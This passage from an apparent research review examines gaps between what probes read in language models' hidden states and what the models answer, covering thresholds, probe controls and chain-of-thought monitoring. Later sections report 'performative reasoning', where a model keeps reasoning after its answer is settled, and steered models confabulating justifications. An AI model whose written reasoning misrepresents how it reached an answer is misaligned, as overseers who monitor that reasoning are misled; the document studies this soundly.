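A larger gap in K did not lead to a larger gain. Gemma had the largest gap and improved by one point, while Llama had the smallest and improved by 3.3. A probe can rank most pairs correctly and still place a wrong answer at the top, so a high K does not guarantee a better choice. The comparison also omits P(True), which had ranked answers better than the other two output-based scores in every setting, so some of the probe's 2.5-point gain might have been possible without access to hidden states.

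### Whether the comparison is fair

Unlike the output-based scores, the probe learned from labelled examples. The labels could have taught it what a correct answer looks like in this dataset, including the usual form of a name, but not the answers themselves. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between training and test facts, and a linear probe is too small to store facts about thousands of unrelated people and products. The negative examples came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd text, so the probe may have learned partly to prefer tidy answers.

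A fairer test would train both the probe and the model's judgement of its own answers. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) describes one possible method, calibration-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on labelled examples to predict whether its answers are correct. But this makes the comparison unfair in the other direction, because fine-tuning changes the model and a probe does not. A lighter option would be to put a few labelled examples in the P(True) prompt.

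Burns and colleagues gained more than four points by moving a cut-off, but this kind of simple recalibration would not improve K because K, like AUC, depends only on the order of the scores. To improve K, a correction has to treat candidates differently, for instance by allowing for how common each name is.

The measured gap also depends on how many output-based scores an experiment includes. Hidden knowledge requires a probe that beats every such score, and the experiment tried three. For Llama, P(True) was far better than the two generation probabilities. Without it, Llama's gap, the smallest of the three, would have looked much larger, and more scores might reduce it further. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) shifts the output scores of Qwen3.5 models, using two parameters and no labels, and recovers answers that normal output scoring misses.

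Read literally, the definition may be impossible to meet at the last layer. A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its hidden state has numbers, so the final hidden state can usually be recovered from the complete list of output probabilities. Any probe on that state would then count as an output-based score. The measured gap is better understood as a difference between two observers. Someone who reads a middle or late layer with a trained probe ranks answers better than someone who computes a few standard scores from the probabilities.

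Other features of the design lower the estimate. Gekhman and colleagues reported results for a single linear probe per model, shared by all four relations, and did not search for the best one. Separate probes for each relation led to similar conclusions in early trials, but a more capable type of probe might find more knowledge. Because the design has errors in both directions, the true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%.

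In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe detects something particular to the model it examines. They used a related task, predicting from the hidden state at the end of a question whether the model will answer correctly. They trained probes on the model's own states and on the states of other models reading the same question. On ordinary test sets of factual questions, the other models' states predicted success about as well for two of the three models. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the questions, so one model's state could be used in place of another's. On questions where the models differed, a model's own states predicted success about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

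Knowledge that models share could inflate K, although shared difficulty can't do so in the same way because K is computed within a single question. If Mistral's hidden states ranked Gemma's candidate answers as well as Gemma's own states do, the ranking would reflect facts that both models hold and reveal little about what is peculiar to Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues did not run that comparison.

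### Recognising an answer and producing it

The probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after it has processed the candidate answer. That state can show that the model represents "Volvo Buses" as a good answer, but not that it represented anything about Volvo Buses when it had processed only the question and was about to write "BMW".

The 40% gap is between the probe and P(True), the best output-based score in every case. Both work from text that includes the candidate answer, and in early trials the probe performed about as well on hidden states from P(True)'s prompt as on those from its own. The gap therefore seems to arise after the model has processed the answer, between the hidden state and the output, which is where codification loss would occur.

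For the 7–9% of questions where the model never sampled the correct answer, the comparison is between recognizing an answer and producing it. A person who fails to recall a name may still pick it out of a list at once, even if the name was not in mind beforehand. Similarly, the fact may never have entered the model's hidden state during generation, so these questions may not be cases of codification loss.

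Results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that models often fail to state facts they can recognize. Models recalled a fact less often when the question reversed the order in which the source text presented it. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts in reverse order, compared with 83% in the original order. Reversed questions were no harder when they came with a list of possible answers. Calderon and colleagues propose that the right prompt or context may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. This explanation could apply to the results of Gekhman and colleagues, who used one wording per question, although Calderon and colleagues found that rewording alone made no significant difference.

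### Larger and newer models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only models of seven to nine billion parameters because sampling and judging so many answers takes a lot of compute. Later studies cover larger models but use other measures in place of K.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, worked with OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published all the training data. They could therefore pick out entities that appear exactly once in that data and write multiple-choice questions about them. Their headline contrast for the smallest model is 84% against 54%. The first number measures how well a linear probe separates correct from incorrect cases and the second is the share of questions answered correctly, and Ye and colleagues themselves warn that such values are not directly comparable. A closer match for answer accuracy is the score of Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier on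 the same rare facts:

| Model size | Answers | Answers, five examples in prompt | Classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.6% | 63.3% | 75.7% |
| 13 billion | 60.9% | 64.3% | 77.5% |
| 32 billion | 68.2% | 67.7% | 79.4% |

Without examples in the prompt, the gap falls from 22 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. For the most frequently mentioned entities, the gap is only about four points at seven billion parameters and less than one point at 32 billion.

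The middle column is relevant to the problem of labels. Adding five solved examples to the prompt cut the smallest model's 22-point gap by almost ten points. Five examples cannot supply facts about hundreds of obscure entities, so a good part of that model's apparent hidden knowledge was information it could state once the prompt showed it how to answer. The examples did not reduce the largest model's gap, which stayed at about 11 points.

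*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar trend on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In models up to Qwen3-32B, the gap between the answers probes decode and the answers models choose generally shrinks as models get larger, but it does not disappear.

Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of the newest commercial models, so the evidence for these models is behavioural. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) used the same four relations to test Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without first writing out reasoning. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode. Reasoning produced correct answers to questions that repeated sampling without it had missed, and less capable models gained more. The content of the reasoning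 was not always necessary. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

These answers were already in the models' parameters, but sampling alone seldom produced them. This is consistent with the finding that smaller models never sampled some answers, but it suggests that the difficulty is in recall. The extra tokens give the model more computation to retrieve the fact, so the hidden state just after the question may not yet have contained it.

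## Where the information is lost between hidden state and answer

When a model gets a factual question wrong, it may have lost the fact on the way to its answer or never recalled it. Villuri and colleagues largely avoided the second possibility by using logic problems, in which the prompt contains everything needed for a solution. They compared how well the hidden states, the output scores and the final answer each separate valid conclusions from invalid ones, which shows at which step the information is lost.

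### A model that answers yes to everything

Each problem gives premises and a candidate conclusion and asks whether the conclusion follows, with a one-word answer of YES or NO. The 600 sets of premises cover 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Every set appears twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, an invalid conclusion that differs from the true one by a single change of meaning. Most foils add or remove a negation. Others swap two items. For example, one true conclusion is that an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested, and its foil swaps the application and the module.

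The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters), answered YES to all 1,200 problems. Half of the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was 50%, and its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Reversing the order of the two options made no difference.

The output scores were more informative. For each problem, Villuri and colleagues computed the logit margin (the logit of YES minus the logit of NO), which had an AUC of 0.887. The model gave YES a higher logit than NO on every problem, but the margin was usually larger when YES was right.

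A linear probe on the hidden states did better still, with an AUC of 0.964. The experimenters trained it on 29 of the 30 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure, so the high AUC could not come from having trained on the test structure. Most of the loss came between the margin and the answer, where AUC fell by 0.387, compared with 0.077 between the probe and the margin.

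### One threshold in the wrong place

A model that has to choose between YES and NO picks YES whenever the margin is above zero. All 1,200 of the small model's margins were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. The differences in margin between valid conclusions and foils were far too small to change the answer.

Moving the cut-off between YES and NO corrects many of the wrong answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted the cut-off on 29 structures and applied it to the 30th. The best cut-off was a margin of about 2.93, at which YES is about 19 times as probable as NO. Answering YES above that margin and NO below it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

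Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled answers. But it relied on knowing that half of the conclusions were valid, which a user with real questions would rarely know. An established alternative, estimating the model's bias from prompts with placeholder content, reached only 55.9%.

The right cut-off also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the experimenters fitted it on one phrasing and used it on another, accuracy was 77–83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63–75% if the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) describes a similar limit in a task about whether a prompt contains enough evidence to answer a question. Even when scores ranked prompts well within a scenario, the threshold did not always work on new scenarios.

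Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the fitted number. Villuri and colleagues recorded the margins on the same problems with and without the examples. With the examples, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.9%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, and the problems stayed in a broadly similar order (rank correlation 0.79). The examples therefore helped mainly by shifting the threshold, and did little to improve the model's ability to tell valid from invalid. A similar shift may partly explain why five solved examples closed nearly half of the gap in the smallest OLMo 2 model. Letting the 0.6B model reason in writing first raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than a better threshold achieved, so the reasoning probably added computation.

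To test whether the offset mattered more generally, the experimenters varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the margin's AUC varied much less. The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for valid and "A" for invalid. In one of these, a four-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03, which means it almost always scored foils above valid conclusions. Changing the threshold could not correct this, because the margin contained the information with its sign reversed.

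The offset did not come from training the model to please its users. Before that training, the base version of the 0.6B model already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

### What changes in larger models

The probe's advantage over the margin was much smaller in larger models of the same family:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
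| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's free answers were less accurate because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, not because of the threshold. Reading its margins directly, with one fitted cut-off, gave 94.2% accuracy.

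An advantage of 0.008 is only just distinguishable from zero, but part of the decline is a ceiling effect, because the margin made few errors in the largest model. In the smallest model, the margin put 11.3% of pairs in the wrong order and the probe put 3.6%. In the largest, the figures were 2.0% and 1.1%, so the probe still avoided almost half of the margin's errors.

The four-billion-parameter model answered 82 of the 1,200 problems wrongly, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). However, the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, against 93.2% for the model, so the probe must have been wrong on about 30 problems that the model got right. Overall, the probe, which had access to the hidden states, was right on about 22 more problems than the model.

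### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the AUCs of the margin and the probe together suggest the cause:

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | high | high | move the cut-off |
| Misaligned readout | near 0.5 | high | use the hidden states |
| Information absent | low | low | none of these |

A readout is misaligned when the direction that determines the margin misses the relevant information. The margin equals u · h, where h is the final hidden state and u is the unembedding row for YES minus the row for NO. Suppose h has two numbers. The first is always 3, and the second is +1 for valid conclusions and −1 for foils. If u = (1, 0), the margin is 3 on every problem, so its AUC is 0.5, but a probe that reads the second number is always right. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) separates the two components in another way,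 by decoding the same final hidden state with the unembedding matrix from a different stage of training.

A real model can combine these problems. In the 0.6B model, the readout direction separated valid conclusions from foils 75% as well as the probe's direction did, so it was both slightly misaligned and badly offset. In the 4B model, the two directions separated them equally well.

Villuri and colleagues used a maze task to check whether a method for finding concealed knowledge would report it where none existed. In the task, an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and a candidate answer states its final position, correctly or incorrectly. Every false position was the true end point of another path with the same number of moves, so the candidate alone did not reveal whether it was correct. When the path was withheld, a probe had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

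The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the diagnosis was that the information was absent, as one would expect of a small model that cannot track so many moves without writing them down. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which suggests that the model had partly worked out the positions. The margin's lead over chance was less than half the probe's, so a wrong threshold was not the main problem on these short paths.

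"Absent" here means only that a linear probe finds little. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment that tried to steer models towards an answer by adding vectors to their hidden states. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the steering worked even though three decoding methods, including a small neural network, failed to read the answer.

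### Losses before the output scores

The threshold accounted for most of the loss in the small model's logic problems, but not in a study of speech. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, played two collections of recordings to five models, which had to say whether each speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. The experimenters compared four accuracies, averaged here over the ten combinations of model and collection:

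| Measured at the same token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emitted answer | 47.4% |
| Option with the highest logit | 47.4% |
| Best linear rule using the option logits | 57.1% |
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 75.2% |

About a third of the 28-point gap came from poor use of the option logits, and the rest from information that those logits did not contain. These shares varied widely. On one of the collections, Phi-4-MM answered correctly 27.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing an answer from its option logits would have reached 35.4%, while the probe reached 72.2%.

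Peng and Nuchged also tested whether the models used the extra information. They paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, then copied part of the hidden state from one recording into the other. Copying the part aligned with the four option words changed the answer up to 36 percentage points more often than copying a random part of the same size. Copying a part outside it, from which a probe could still read the emotion, added at most 2.1 points. The directions that the probe relied on therefore had little influence on what the models said.

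A gap can also appear to persist in much larger models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 80 causal questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes were right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes/no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. Recalibrating the yes/no scores barely helped. Asking instead for a choice between two causal directions, labelled A and B, raised one seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 26% to 99%, so the model could express the answer in another format.

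The size of this gap is uncertain. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels partly coincide with the format of the question, so the probe may have detected the format. They also built a stricter set of items that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On those items, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model's yes/no answers were both always right, so there was no gap.

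In longer texts, the loss can begin well before the final scores. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, trained older models to turn database entries into sentences. One of them, BART, left out largely the same items whichever rule it used for choosing words. Probes could detect the omissions in the vectors BART computed from the input before generating any text. The signal for the missing items seems to have been weaker from the start. If so, the loss did not come only from putting the hidden states into words.

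### Controls that a probe needs

A probe can score well even if the language model hasn't worked out the answer, most simply because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this by training the same type of probe on random labels. Their main task was to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The hidden states cannot contain these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag belongs to which word.

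A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's extra 0.1 point of accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it found more grammar in the hidden states. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity.

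A control with random labels has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought lead to the right answer when an experimenter copies them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average AUC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

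In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) held out whole types of arithmetic error to check that their probe did more than recognise what familiar mistakes look like. Villuri and colleagues similarly held out whole logical structures.

#### What the input alone gives away

An input-only baseline measures how well an observer can predict the correct answer from the prompt text alone. In the logic task, counting the words that the conclusion shared with the premises gave an AUC of 0.759. Villuri and colleagues also removed the premises from the prompt and trained a probe on the resulting hidden states. Nobody can judge validity without the premises, yet this probe had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a matching probe with the premises.

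The probe could therefore get more than two-thirds of its lead over chance from the conclusion alone, probably because many foils sound implausible. Without the premises, it reached 0.933 on negated foils but only 0.592 on foils that were natural sentences with two roles exchanged. With the premises, it reached 0.915 on the role-exchanged foils, which are the best evidence that the model checked the logic. Comparing the probe, margin and answer still shows where a signal was lost, but much of that signal was plausibility.

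Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly should also be compared with baselines that use only the prompt. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved accuracy by at most three percentage points over the best such baseline, and reduced it on one group of questions. All the differences were within the noise.

#### What the written answer gives away

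If a model writes its answer before the probe reads its hidden states, the probe should also be compared with a baseline that uses only the answer's text. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten surface features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the four-billion-parameter model, with labels that two judges agreed on, the surface features had an AUC of 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818. Adding the hidden states to the surface features did not improve the predictions. Many of the wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot from the text.

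This matches a finding in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) that the length of a response often predicts factual errors as well as more complex detectors do. Neither result rules out that hidden states contain information about correctness. But if an experiment lets a model write freely and has no baseline using surface features such as length, it cannot show that the hidden states contain more of this information than the text does. One-word answers avoid the problem because they have almost no surface features.

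Labels can create a similar illusion. When Villuri and colleagues labelled answers by matching keywords, surface features predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.870 and the probe with 0.856, and both still worked on new logical structures. The keyword rule counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, but the judges accepted only 5.5%. The rule depended on the form of the answer, so any classifier that picked up on form could predict the labels.

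A label can also be accurate but describe something other than what the researcher wants to know. Goel and colleagues planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected the error with an AUC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Detecting a mistake in the context with a probe doesn't show that the model represents its final answer as wrong, so researchers need to test that claim directly.

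#### Whether the model uses the information

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information a probe reads, and removing the probe's direction from the hidden state is a poor way to test this. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that the information usually remains after this removal. Suppose the hidden state holds the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The model's answers collapse if it relies on the first copy and stay the same if it relies on the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the hidden state still contains it.

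After removing a direction, Jiang trained new probes, which recovered the original accuracy in nearly every case. A better test is to keep removing directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the model's loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. In this test, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random directions. Some of the same representations had seemed irrelevant when Jiang removed only one direction.

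### Capability labels, analogies and recipes

Three other studies from 2026 report gaps between probes and prompted answers. These gaps look quite different from the main reported figures when we consider the same controls.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests to an AI assistant into eight classes by whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. On 920 test requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the full class 94.0% of the time. The model's own answers were correct 68.0% of the time, with the definitions and four examples in its prompt. The gap for three other models was 25 to 38 points.

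The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests. Text classifiers trained on the same requests, without access to Llama's hidden states, scored 83–86%, and one of them only counted words and letter sequences. The best classifier beat Llama's own answers by 18 points, so most of the 26-point gap between the probes and those answers could be due to the labelled training. The remaining eight points are better evidence for information in the hidden states, as are the results on a separate set of requests with misleading wording, where the probes scored about 60% and the text classifiers 36–39%. Choo and colleagues did not test whether models use this information when they choose a tool.

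The largest contrast between probing and prompting comes from a study of analogies, *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026). It measured how well models rank candidate passages by their similarity to a given one, using mean average precision, which is 1 when all the right candidates come first. A probe on a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, while the same model scored 0.18 when prompted. The large closed models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 when prompted, so some models can do the task this way.

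The passages in that test were phrases from Augustine's Latin sermons, and the right answers were phrases with a parallel structure. Such phrases tend to be close together, and ranking the candidates by distance alone scored 0.984, better than the probe. The hidden states came from a pass through the whole sermon, so they could reflect each phrase's position, but the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove that clue. When prompted, the small model put fewer than half of the pairs in the right order, so it may have been unable to follow the instructions. On the study's other task, finding stories with the same moral, there was no gap between the probe and the prompted small model. Both scored about 0.35, while the closed models scored about 0.82.

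In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found that a model's own answers predicted its recipes more accurately than probes of its hidden state did. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, then used probes to predict from the prompt which of these ingredients a recipe would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, 6.4 points better than always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient (77.4%). When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would use, its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy.

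The 6.4-point gain may not reflect the training at all. A recipe for Scandinavian salmon leaves out soy sauce with or without a ban, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the cuisine. Nearly all of the gain came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between dishes. There was still a different gap, because the trained model could hardly state the rule even though its answers about individual dishes contained information about it. When asked to list the ingredients it avoided, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

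### Why one threshold cannot explain a ranking gap

Villuri and colleagues attribute most of the apparent hidden knowledge in their logic task to the threshold. The threshold cannot explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found for facts, because their measure, K, depends only on how a model ranks the candidate answers to a question, and moving a threshold doesn't change that ranking. A possible exception is that a large offset pushes the probability of "correct" close to 1 for all candidates, where rounding can turn small differences into ties, which K counts as failures.

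Most of the factual gap must come from something that differs between candidates. A familiar name might get a higher score whatever the question is, or the readout might miss part of what the hidden state contains about a particular answer. The second explanation would correspond to the drop from 0.964 to 0.887 in the logic task, which no threshold can fix either. That drop almost vanished in larger models, but this is weak evidence about the size of the factual gap, because the logic prompts contained all the necessary information and the factual questions did not.

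Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question can also show information that the usual output scores miss. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this in models that pass each token through the same layers several times. A probe on hidden states from before either attempt had stated an answer scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A baseline that combined the model's token probabilities with features of the question did so in 52%.

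Question difficulty and a global threshold cannot explain this difference, because both are the same for the two attempts. The sample is small, and the probe's 95% interval is 64% to 83%. The baseline did not take into account whether the reasoning written so far was sound, so a capable reader of the same text might do better than 52%.

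## What written reasoning leaves out

When a model gives a one-word answer, researchers have only that word to compare with a hidden state. Many current models first write a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, and researchers can repeat the comparison at every point in it. This shows when the answer becomes readable in the hidden states and when the text reveals it. The chain of thought can also omit what caused the answer, such as a hint in the prompt. Researchers measure these omissions by planting hints themselves.

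### Predicting the answer from an unfinished chain

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions. They took 5,280 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, using a probe, a forced answer and a text reader.

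A linear probe on a single token's hidden state barely beat chance, with 31.9% accuracy for R1 on MMLU. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and classifies the weighted mixture of their hidden states. It averaged 88.0% accuracy over all positions, compared with 28.2% for one trained on random labels. The answer seems to be readable only at certain tokens.

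To force an answer, the experimenters inserted text that ends the reasoning and begins the reply, then compared the model's scores for the letters A to D. The text reader was another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. It received the question, the options and the reasoning so far, and had to name the answer the first model's reasoning pointed to or reply "N/A". The experimenters told it not to solve the question itself or treat a neutral review of the options as evidence.

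Boppana and colleagues then compared how fast the predictions improved. They divided each chain into stretches of 5%, smoothed the accuracy curves and averaged the difference between their slopes:

rate = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy |.

Suppose the probe rises steadily from 80% to 95% over the whole chain while the reader rises from 20% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.75, so the rate is 0.60, which is also the probe's lead at the start. If both have the same slope, the rate is zero, even if the probe stays 20 points ahead.

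| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the first step, while the reader became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started out much less accurate and improved more gradually. The probe was trained only on MMLU, so it might have missed early answers on the harder test, but forcing an answer requires no training and gave almost the same very low rate for R1. The difference between the tests was much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond was about half its rate on MMLU.

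### Easy and hard questions

MMLU questions mostly test recall, so a model can often retrieve the answer while it processes the question, and its later reasoning adds little to the choice. GPQA-Diamond questions usually take several steps, so the early hidden states may not contain the answer yet. When the target is the final answer, the codification loss is therefore large at the start of the reasoning on an easy question and disappears by the end, when the model states its answer. On hard questions, the loss can stay small throughout. This is encouraging for monitoring written reasoning on difficult tasks, but it applies only to the final answer, not to the other information in the hidden states.

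A question's difficulty also depends on the model answering it. Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to four smaller versions of R1 as well, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average probe accuracy was 55.4% for the smallest and 73.4% for the largest, compared with 88.0% for the full model. The probe's advantage over the reader was also smaller in these models, especially in the first half of the chain. The probes themselves may explain part of this trend, because many of those for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to decode the answer at all.

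The reader was at a disadvantage because it wasn't allowed to solve the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave R1 another 300 MMLU questions, and it answered about 90% correctly. Anyone with the answer key could have predicted about 90% of R1's answers without reading its reasoning, which is roughly as well as the probe did on its own questions. A strong reader that was free to work out the answers would probably have done well early on too. The MMLU result shows that the model's choice appears late in the text, but it doesn't show that a capable reader with the question couldn't guess that choice.

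Written reasoning can leave out how sure the model already was. On a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. The name suggests an intention to mislead, which the experiment did not test. They point to training that rewards right answers and gives the model little reason to disclose a conclusion early.

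Rechecking an answer can also be useful. As R1 reasoned about a Python question, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38, the text turned to Python 3 syntax, and the probe's prediction changed with it.

Phrases that signal a change of course, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", were about half as common in chains where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout. For R1 on MMLU, they appeared 0.020 times per step in those chains and 0.045 times per step in the others. This difference is some evidence that the phrases reflect real uncertainty. But they did not reliably appear just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction, and the pattern varied with the model, the test and the length of the window.

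The probe could also save computation. Stopping R1 when the probe first reached 95% confidence, and using the probe's answer, kept 97% of R1's MMLU accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence kept the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens, so even on hard questions R1 often kept writing at length after its answer was nearly settled.

### Answers before any reasoning

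The clearest way to test for an early answer is to probe the model before it has written anything, when there is no reasoning text for the probe to pick up. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) with five older models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained specifically to reason. The tasks were yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence about the past contains an anachronism. The researchers took the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning, subtracted the average of those that led to "no" from the average of those that led to "yes", and used the resulting direction **w** as the probe.

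| Task | Average AUC before reasoning | Average accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

Answers were easiest to predict on the tasks where reasoning helped least, which is consistent with the difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The relationship is loose, because reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logic, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. The experiment also had no input-only baseline. Any reader can tell the answer from a sentence that puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, so a high AUC on such sentences is little evidence of anything specific to the model.

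Cox and colleagues went further and tried to change the answers. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state in one layer,

h′ = h + αw,

and compared the effect with a push of equal length in a random direction at right angles to **w**. Pushing along **w** flipped more answers for every model and task, most distinctly in the two largest models. The random pushes also flipped many, levelling off near 50%, which is the rate to expect from a model that has been reduced to guessing.

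The steered models often wrote reasoning to match the steered answer. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible, but when steered it changed its answer and justified it by stating that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. They use the term non-entailment for cases where the model stated true premises and drew the opposite conclusion. For example, one model reasoned that limes are the cheapest fruit, so the statement that limes are the cheapest is implausible. GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 200 steered answers and found 47 with only confabulation, 40 with only non-entailment and 108 with both, which looks more like general damage than a coherent defence of a chosen answer.

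The causal claim has further limits. The experimenters kept adding **w** while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from pushing the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no". The early answer was also easy to override. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but replacing it with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed 52–78% of the answers about anachronisms. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason, early answers were much harder to read on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect even on that task. The strongest evidence for answers fixed in advance therefore comes from models that were not trained to depend on their reasoning.

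### When a preference becomes stable

A probe depends on its training, and letting the model finish can be uninformative. With greedy decoding, restarting a model halfway through its own text reproduces the same ending, whether or not it had settled on an answer by then. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid both problems by computing the model's preference from its own probabilities at each step:

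δ = log P(the answer phrase for "yes") − log P(the answer phrase for "no").

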